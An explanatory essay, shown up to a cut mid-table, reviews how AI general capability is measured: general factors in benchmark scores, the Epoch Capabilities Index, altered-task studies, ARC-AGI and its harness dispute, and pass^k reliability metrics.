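This is 83% of the total. The first principal component is the weighted sum that captures the most variance, and here the best weights barely improve on equal ones. If the three tests had been unrelated, the first component would have captured only a third. Its share can't fall below one divided by the number of tests, so the baseline for five tests is 20%, not zero.

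Some studies instead use factor analysis, which estimates the hidden variables behind the variance that tests share and sets aside the variance specific to each test. The two methods usually give similar percentages, but the figures aren't interchangeable.

### One factor or several

Ilić and Gignac took public scores for 3,862 models and removed near-copies, which left 591. All 66 correlations between the twelve tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between different mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

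Andrej Karpathy's claim that abilities are highly correlated in people but not in AI is therefore wrong if it is about test scores. He may have meant that models' weaknesses don't match what people find difficult, which is compatible with these results. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower in Icelandic than in Serbian, all of them would have a jagged profile, but the two scores would be perfectly correlated across models.

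The 66% figure is probably too high for abilities in general. Nine of the twelve tests come from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none measures spatial ability, memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this but reply that, in people, even verbal tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

A correlation also depends on the quality of the tests. The lowest of the 66 correlations, at 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam. Both sets were short, and the models averaged about 32% on them when guessing would give 25%, so luck probably strongly affected the scores.

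Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability". They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, where achievement means that some models have simply learned more of what the tests cover.

A smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation was 0.56, and the factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, together explained 82% of the variance. Language modelling here means skill at predicting the next piece of text, which Ilić and Gignac did not test. Burnell and colleagues say the statistical fit was poor, and 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

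These results don't really conflict. The comprehension factor correlated with both the reasoning factor (0.51) and the language modelling factor (0.43), so a general factor could sit above all three. The theory of human abilities behind the ten-ability definition of AGI has the same structure. The number of factors researchers find also depends partly on which tests they include.

Other analyses find that a few numbers capture most of the variation in models' scores. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three components explained about 97% of the variance across a set of standard benchmarks. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming. They used these components to predict how models would do on other tasks.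 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this regularity to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An ordinary average would be unfair to a model that had taken only the hardest tests. The ECI instead estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, from all the available results at once. Epoch AI links them with an S-shaped curve:

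expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.3, the same three models would score 5%, 50% and 95%. A steep benchmark is good for separating models near its difficulty but of little use for separating models far above or below it.

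A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that make the expected scores best match the real ones. Benchmarks that several models have taken help to place other benchmarks on the same scale. If an old model and a newer one have both taken test B, and the newer one has also taken the harder test C, their results on B help to place C. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would not change the expected scores, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI chose 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

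The units are therefore a convention. *General capability*, a forum post on such scales, compares the ECI to IQ, where a 15-point gain needn't represent the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

The ECI is useful for comparing models tested on different benchmarks, but it can't show that a single ability exists, because the method assumes one number per model. One could also give every handyman a single star rating, whether or not those good at plumbing were also good at tiling. The errors in the ECI's predictions are more informative. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main pattern left after removing general capability distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models. A set of reading notes on Epoch's method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, loosely describes "Claudiness" as being good at code and bad at everything else. So at least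 one company's models have a recognisable profile that a single number misses. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

### Two skills that improve every year

Scores can be strongly correlated even if the skills behind them have nothing to do with each other. Suppose four companies each release a model every year, and testers score every model on translation and programming. In these invented results, the translation score comes first:

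| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10, 10 | 10, 30 | 30, 10 | 30, 30 |
| Year 2 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |
| Year 3 | 50, 50 | 50, 70 | 70, 50 | 70, 70 |
| Year 4 | 70, 70 | 70, 90 | 90, 70 | 90, 90 |

Within any one year, translation and programming scores are uncorrelated, so knowing that a model translates better than its rivals doesn't help predict how well it programs. But over all 16 models the correlation is 0.83, and the first principal component explains 92% of the variance. This general factor comes entirely from both scores rising by 20 points a year, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

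Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the model rankings on each pair. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, a surprisingly small difference. However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher between benchmarks that cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

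Krakauer tried to correct for this by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. In the invented data, this would remove the correlation completely. In his data, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Some models did better than others of the same age on several benchmarks at once, so the general factor isn't just a product of time.

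### Size, text and targets

Models of the same age still differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them. Anthropic announced three versions of Claude 3 together, and the smallest was noticeably weaker than the largest. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities, and those abilities, along with some measurement error, affect the scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this model, which also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the approach Ruan and colleagues used.

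Size can't be the whole explanation. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, so size accounts for less than a third of the differences. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the original GPT-3 scored −0.02 on the reasoning factor, while a version trained further on human feedback scored 3.58, the highest of any model. Both have 175 billion parameters.

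Training text also makes skills improve together. History and chemistry are both spread through the same web pages, so a developer who doubles the web text a model trains on will usually double both, whereas a student can read a lot of history and no chemistry. Models trained on more text would therefore do better in both subjects even if learning one didn't help with the other.

Developers' choices have a similar effect. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and a company with enough money can work on all of them at once. If its training data contain the answers to one public exam, they may well contain the answers to others. By contrast, nobody designs each new generation of people to beat the previous one on a published list of tests.

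### Full marks and missing scores

Saturated benchmarks can make a general factor look weaker than it is. Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated above 90%. Once the best models all score between 95% and 98% on a test, the differences between them depend largely on luck and on mistakes in the answer key, which won't correlate with scores on other tests. An analysis limited to recent models may therefore find little in common between old tests just because those tests are saturated.

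Missing scores are a more serious problem. Krakauer's table has 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half the cells are empty because developers stopped reporting some old tests and early models predate the newer tests. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the benchmarks behind the 90% figure. With a sixth benchmark, a harder version of MMLU, the sample shrank to nine models and the first component's share fell to 62%. It isn't clear how much of that fall came from the new test and how much from losing ten models.

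The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a decline over time in the share of variance explained by the first component. On four benchmarks, that share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones, released when companies were introducing models trained to reason at length. Krakauer suggests that companies had begun to specialise.

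The last figure provides almost no evidence. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because so few results nearly always show some pattern by chance. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few for a significance test. The earlier figures are stronger evidence, since if eight models' scores were shuffled, the first component would explain more than 61% of the variance only one time in twenty. A decline from 92% to 80% is therefore possible, but the comparison is only between eight models and seven.

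Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five benchmark scores and correlated what remained. Most of the correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he took as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the method itself produces negative correlations. When five tests contribute almost equally to a component, removing it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for every model, so the average correlation between them has to be about −1/4. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school maths and short programming exercises (0.53), so there may be smaller clusters of ability under the general factor.

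### Breadth and depth of knowledge

Most of these benchmarks ask one question at a time, so they test whether a model knows something about many subjects. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) tested how far models could go into a single subject. It starts with easy questions. When a model answers correctly, the software picks out something the model mentioned, looks up a fact about it and asks a harder question. A model that mentions influenza viruses might next have to say which mutations make them resistant to a particular drug. There are 30 questions at each level.

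The depth score is calculated as if a wrong answer ended a line of questioning. If a model gets 80% right at the first level and 50% at each of the next two, the shares of lines that continue past each level are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and its depth is their sum, 1.4. Five models took the test in medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. They got at least 92% of the easiest questions right, but between 17% and 77% of those at a professional level. Their depth ranged from 3.45 to 7.55.

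Sheppert then compared the average depth of four of the models with their rankings on ordinary benchmarks:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| Depth | 1st | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |

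Sheppert concludes that breadth and depth are distinct. Model B's drop from second to fourth suggests that broad exams can miss something. But the depth ranking is very close to the programming ranking, even though programming has little obvious connection with knowing about ancient Rome. With only four models, rankings can easily be similar or different by chance. Each model is also asked different questions, depending on its earlier answers, and another language model marks the answers.

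The comparison leaves out the fifth model, which came last in all four subjects. The order of the other four changed from subject to subject. We would expect this if a general factor separated clearly better models from clearly worse ones but helped little in choosing between close rivals. A hospital deciding between two leading models should therefore test them on medicine, even if their overall scores are similar.

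### A statistical factor and a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical summary and as a cause. The summary exists whenever the scores on a set of tests are positively correlated. A cause would be something inside the model, such as a general method of reasoning, that contributes to its success on all the tests. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the general factor in human test scores is a cause, so finding a strong factor in models can hardly settle whether it is a cause there.

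In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation for correlated test scores that doesn't require a single cause. If mental work depends on thousands of small, unrelated skills and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests will share about half the skills each one uses. Their scores will then have a correlation of about 0.5, close to the figure for people. If each test used three quarters of the skills, the correlation would be about 0.75, close to the figure for models. Dhar and colleagues likewise argue that scores rise together because tasks require some of the same skills. This explanation fits the correlations as well as a single ability does.

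The effects of further training are better evidence because they show what happens when developers change a model. If one ability underlay every score, a change that improved it should raise them all. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on the language modelling factor (−0.50). That result comes from comparing different models, but OpenAI also found that training GPT-3 on human feedback made it more helpful while lowering its scores on several benchmarks. Some abilities can evidently improve while others get worse, though a common ability could still underlie a smaller group of tasks, such as those that require reasoning.

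*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the single factor it finds mainly as a sign of a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. It recommends adding tests of more basic and distinct mental abilities. If models' scores on those tests also rose and fell together, the case for a broad common ability would be stronger.

But correlations would still miss any task that all models fail. When every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no correlation with anything and drops out of the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories under the ten-ability definition. Models could all share this weakness and still have a very strong general factor, because the factor depends only on the tasks where they differ.

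## Tests with altered and unfamiliar tasks

A weakness that every model shares won't show up when researchers compare models with one another. Changing the tasks is a more direct test. If a model adds well because it has learned how addition works, it should add about as well in an unfamiliar notation, provided the new sums take no more steps than the old ones. A model that had only picked up common sums and habits from its training text would do much worse. The same applies to new tasks, since habits help little with a task unlike anything in the training text.

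Both kinds of test are hard to run well. An altered task may be harder for reasons unrelated to generality, and a task that looks new may closely resemble examples in the training data.

### Addition in base 9

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues built eleven pairs of ordinary and altered tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In one altered task, a model added two-digit numbers in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. In 35 + 46, the last digits add up to one nine and two left over, so the answer ends in 2 and 1 is carried. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which makes the answer 82, where base ten would give 81. The steps are the same in both bases. Other altered tasks used a chess game that starts with the knights and bishops swapped, or a version of the programming language Python that counts items from one instead of zero.

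GPT-4 and three other models usually beat chance under the altered rules but did clearly worse than under the ordinary ones, so their skill was partly specific to the usual version of each task. GPT-4 had not simply memorised its sums, though, or it would have got almost nothing right in base 9.

One objection is that people would do worse too. Most adults have decades of practice in base 10 but would be slow and make mistakes in base 9, and nobody would conclude from this that they can't add. Wu and colleagues accepted this, but expected people to get the answers right given enough time.

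In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested both people and GPT models. They used letter puzzles like the ones on which GPT-3 had impressed Chalmers, but with shuffled alphabets. People's scores stayed high, while the models' scores fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. A drop in a model's score is better evidence of a weakness in the model if people's scores don't drop too, but it doesn't show which part of the task caused the drop.

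### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues kept the rule the same and varied how likely the answer was as a piece of text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, for example, "the" becomes "gur". Decoding a letter takes the same work whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was likely text and only 13% when it was unlikely. A network trained to predict text seems to favour likely text even when the rule gives a different answer.

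People also make this sort of error. Psychologists have long known that people accept bad arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. But someone who patiently looked up each letter in a table would decode nonsense as accurately as meaningful text, so the cipher result is harder to excuse than the base 9 result.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better when McCoy's team repeated the test in 2024, decoding 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. The gap between the two, in percentage points, had not shrunk. The largest improvements came on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Reasoning training evidently helped more with unusual rules than with the bias toward likely answers.

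### School mathematics with new numbers

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, is a particular worry for public benchmarks. GSM8K, a common benchmark, consists of word problems in school mathematics. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that repeated the published answers from memory would get the new versions wrong.

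Almost every model scored lower on the new versions. Some small models lost several points, while GPT-4o lost well under one, so memory of the original problems can't explain much of GPT-4o's success on them.

Scores fell more with a second alteration, which added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem a boy picks kiwis over three days, and the remark is that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. One small model lost more than 65 points on problems like this, and o1-preview, the best of those tested, lost 17.5.

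Children make a similar mistake. In a French study from around 1980, teachers told pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and most of the pupils calculated one from those numbers. Researchers usually take this as a sign that the children had learned what school problems look like and had stopped asking whether they made sense. The same explanation may apply to the models, though most people who can do university mathematics no longer make this mistake.

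Reasoning models still have this weakness, though to a lesser degree. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) searched for irrelevant sentences that would make a model more likely to err when added to any mathematics problem. One, about cats sleeping for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers had picked the sentences for their effect, and a model whose error rate rises from 2% to 5% is still nearly always right, but an irrelevant sentence should make no difference.

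Another test from 2025, *MATH-Perturb*, changed hard competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. The score of the reasoning model o1-mini fell by about 16 points, and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. The altered problems were also harder, so part of the drop would be expected from any student.

All these models are now old. The figures suggest that between 2023 and 2025 new numbers and unusual rules became much less of a problem, while irrelevant details and plausible wrong answers continued to cause errors. They don't show how large those errors are in the models of late 2026.

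### Intelligence as efficient learning

However researchers alter a familiar task, a model may have seen something like the altered version. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. He proposed measuring this efficiency, arguing that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough practice data or built-in knowledge.

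Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and courses of training, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training examples don't supply. Suppose two systems, each with prior knowledge worth 0.1, reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. If one needs experience worth 0.2, it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. If the other needs experience worth 1.1, it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5.

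Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that solve the task. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so the formula works as a guide for designing tests. A language model's many abilities also count for little under the formula, because the model had trillions of words of experience to learn them from.

Chollet designed his own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly equal. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and symmetry. Every task has a different rule, and a person needs about 30 seconds to solve one. In 2020 the winner of a public contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written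 operations. The best contest score in 2024 was 53.5%.

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid progress. In March 2025 ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet had set up with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released a harder version in the same format. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists resistance to brute-force search among the new version's design goals. People take about five minutes per task. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

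Keeping the test grids private did not protect them fully. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful ones. The hidden puzzles are then no longer very new to the model, although it has never seen them. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, without mentioning the test's name or any colours, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the colour code that the puzzles use. The model had evidently met a good deal of ARC material in training, though this doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

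### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to do it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

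The designers rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, to rule out lucky wins. They also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This rule is lenient, because if each game takes a program of 100 lines, two games that share a 120-line solution would still be accepted, even though the second game adds only 20 lines.

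Scores depend on the number of actions as well as on winning. For each level a model finishes,

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

with a cap slightly above 1. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, not 50%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so a model that finishes the first three at twice the human number of actions earns 6/15 × 25%, or 10%. A low total can hide a fair amount of success.

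The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game is within human reach, but a typical person doesn't win them all. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished it, though six or more finished many of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but this one is consistent with how the foundation selected the games.

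### From 0.5% to 99.9%

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.50%. The foundation wrote in April that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own method of managing context.

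The argument about harnesses, the special software built around a model, had begun before Astra. The foundation originally wanted to test models without them because it had seen how misleading they could be. It had hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The researchers presumably supplied much of the intelligence behind the first result.

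OpenAI objected that the official setup discarded the private reasoning its models produce before they reply. After each move, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The setup also dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew longer than 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises old material to make room. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison between companies fair.

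With Astra it ran both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of private reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter and used half the tokens. Under the standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which the standard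 harness keeps.

Neither harness supplies a strategy for the games, so the adapter differs from the ones that the hired researchers built. The adapter also seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with another company's model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread in the press mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, still a very large gain in two months.

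Other companies soon caught up. By 20 November 2026 the foundation's table showed scores above 96% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though it doesn't list the harness used for each score. A model can do well on the older, static puzzles but very poorly on the unfamiliar games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

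### What a near-perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize did not treat Astra's release as the arrival of AGI, although some executives did. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, which the real world mostly lacks. The foundation does regard the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, and that seems right, because Astra learned the rules of games that their designers had tried hard to make unfamiliar. Its notes show that it did so using a compact shorthand it had invented for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its planned moves.

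Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could win.

Even so, Astra may not be more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. The score counts moves in the game but not the computation a model does between them. It also leaves out the experience a model gained in training, which belongs in the denominator of his formula. The games contain no words or symbols, which was meant to make such experience useless, but a model that has practised on many other games may still have learned how games of this kind tend to work. The best adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 each. The human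 testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The private games were deliberately unlike the public ones, so practice on the public set alone would probably not have been enough. But developers could have trained on millions of generated games, just as they could with the grid puzzles. Without access to OpenAI's training data, outsiders can't determine whether Astra learned to learn unfamiliar things in general or only unfamiliar grid games. A test in a new format would be more informative than more games of the same kind. Even then, success would be evidence only about that format, since no test of general intelligence is generally accepted, as AGI Society notes.

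### A task with every step known

A large model's failures are hard to trace to their causes because nobody has a complete list of what the model needed to learn. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by training very small networks on an artificial game with known rules.

In each round, four weights land in five slots, and only the total in the first slot matters. A low total turns a hidden switch off, a high total turns it on, and a middling total leaves it alone. The switch sets the chances for the next round:

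| Switch | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network is given the weights and has to predict these chances. Training rewards only the prediction, so the network has to learn to add up the first slot and keep track of the switch without being taught either step.

Tsiokos then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the slot totals from the network's internal state. The probe could read the first slot's total on 26–37% of boards in untrained networks and on 97–98% in trained ones. For the other four slots, its success fell from 24–37% to 5–10% after training. A more flexible probe did better on those slots, so the information was still there but harder to extract. When Tsiokos changed the game so that all five totals mattered, all five became readable, which indicates that the networks had learned the parts of addition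 that the game required.

This suggests one way an altered task could expose a gap. If the rules changed so that the third slot controlled the switch, a network trained on the original game would probably have to relearn most of the task, even though adding up the third slot is exactly as hard as adding up the first.

The networks' average error was tiny, but some of their mistakes were as bad as possible. Tsiokos built sequences in which a low or high board set the switch and up to eight middling boards followed. The worst error in the predicted chances was about 0.25, on a scale that takes half the sum of the differences:

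(|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/2|) / 2 = 1/4

This equals the full difference between the two rows of the table, so the network predicted about as badly as if it had the switch in the wrong position. In normal play, eight middling boards in a row come up about once in 65,000 tries, so failures on such sequences barely affect the average. In a related experiment, three networks misread a total of 473 boards, 433 of which had first-slot totals right next to a cutoff.

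Tsiokos gave networks better totals by connecting a learned calculation of them to the part of the network that makes the prediction, and misreadings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Some networks still failed a few of the tests even when they received correct totals, and Tsiokos could not fully explain why.

These networks have about 40,000 parameters and are not language models, and each condition had only three training runs. Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems learn in the same patchy way. Still, the study shows that uneven skill can arise even when the training data cover the task well, which is evidence against attributing every gap in a model's abilities to something missing from its training text.

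It also shows how easily further training can damage a skill. Tsiokos started with three networks that calculated the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained them a little more on the prediction alone. After a single update with the usual training method, they got 393, 5 and 518 cases right. Much smaller updates did far less harm. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem when it trained GPT-3 on human feedback.

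## Repeated trials and the measurement of reliability

Tsiokos's small networks had a tiny average error but made a few terrible mistakes. An average can also hide variation between attempts at the same task. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request may produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. Most benchmark scores don't show this variation, because they give the share of tasks solved, often from a single attempt at each.

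Suppose two models try the same 100 tasks. Model A solves the same 50 every time and never solves the others. Model B has an even chance on every task. Over eight attempts per task, we would expect these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 50% | 99.6% |
| Tasks solved all eight times | 50% | 0.4% |

With more attempts, the share of tasks that Model B solves at least once approaches 100%, and the share it solves every time approaches 0%. B is therefore twice as broad as A if one success is enough to count a task, but it can do almost nothing if every attempt has to succeed.

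Whether A or B is more useful depends on the work. B suits someone who can easily check a result and try again, such as a programmer with good tests, who would need two attempts per task on average. A client who can't read the language of a translation can't tell which of B's attempts are good, and would be better off with A once somebody has found out which jobs A can do.

### Pass@k and pass^k

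Programmers who test models on code often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For work that has to go right every time, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. If p is a model's chance of success on a task and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

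pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the model can ever solve, and pass^k falls towards the share it always solves.

A model with a 90% chance of solving every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A model that solves half the tasks every time and the other half 80% of the time also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or about 58%. A model that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 90% on both measures. A model that averages 90% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%.

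These differences appear only when somebody repeats the same task. If the eight tasks are drawn at random from a long list, each of the three models has a 43% chance of completing them all. An accountant who runs the same few jobs every week can therefore benefit from a model that always fails on the same tasks, but a receptionist who can't predict what the next caller will want gets no such benefit.

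Pass^k alone doesn't separate breadth from reliability either. A pass^8 of 50% could come from Model A or from a model with a 92% chance of success on every task. Their average success rates differ, at 50% for Model A and 92% for the other model.

Testers don't know p, only that a model succeeded in c of n attempts. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failures. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no failures, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, but this shortcut gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

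### The same customer eight times

τ-bench puts a model to work as a customer-service agent for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), while another language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one of these requests, so she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The conversation goes differently every time, but only one final state of the shop's database is correct. Software checks the database and looks for the two amounts in the agent's replies. This check is fast but incomplete, because an agent can pass after skipping a confirmation that the rules require.

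GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, but its pass^8 on the shop tasks was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues correctly took this as a sign of inconsistency. However, if GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have been fairly dependable on a sizeable minority of the tasks and much worse on the others.

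The airline scores now look doubtful, because later researchers found errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 tasks. An agent that did everything right could fail such a task in every trial and would then seem unable to do it. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench, a newer version of the test, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as people do when they phone technical support. *CAST* (2026) uses pass^k on both the original benchmark and τ-trait, a version with more varied customers.

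### Reliability and accuracy since 2024

A broader comparison appears in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests a general assistant on web research, files and reasoning in several steps. Following practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they split reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all:

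| Part | What it means | How they tested it |
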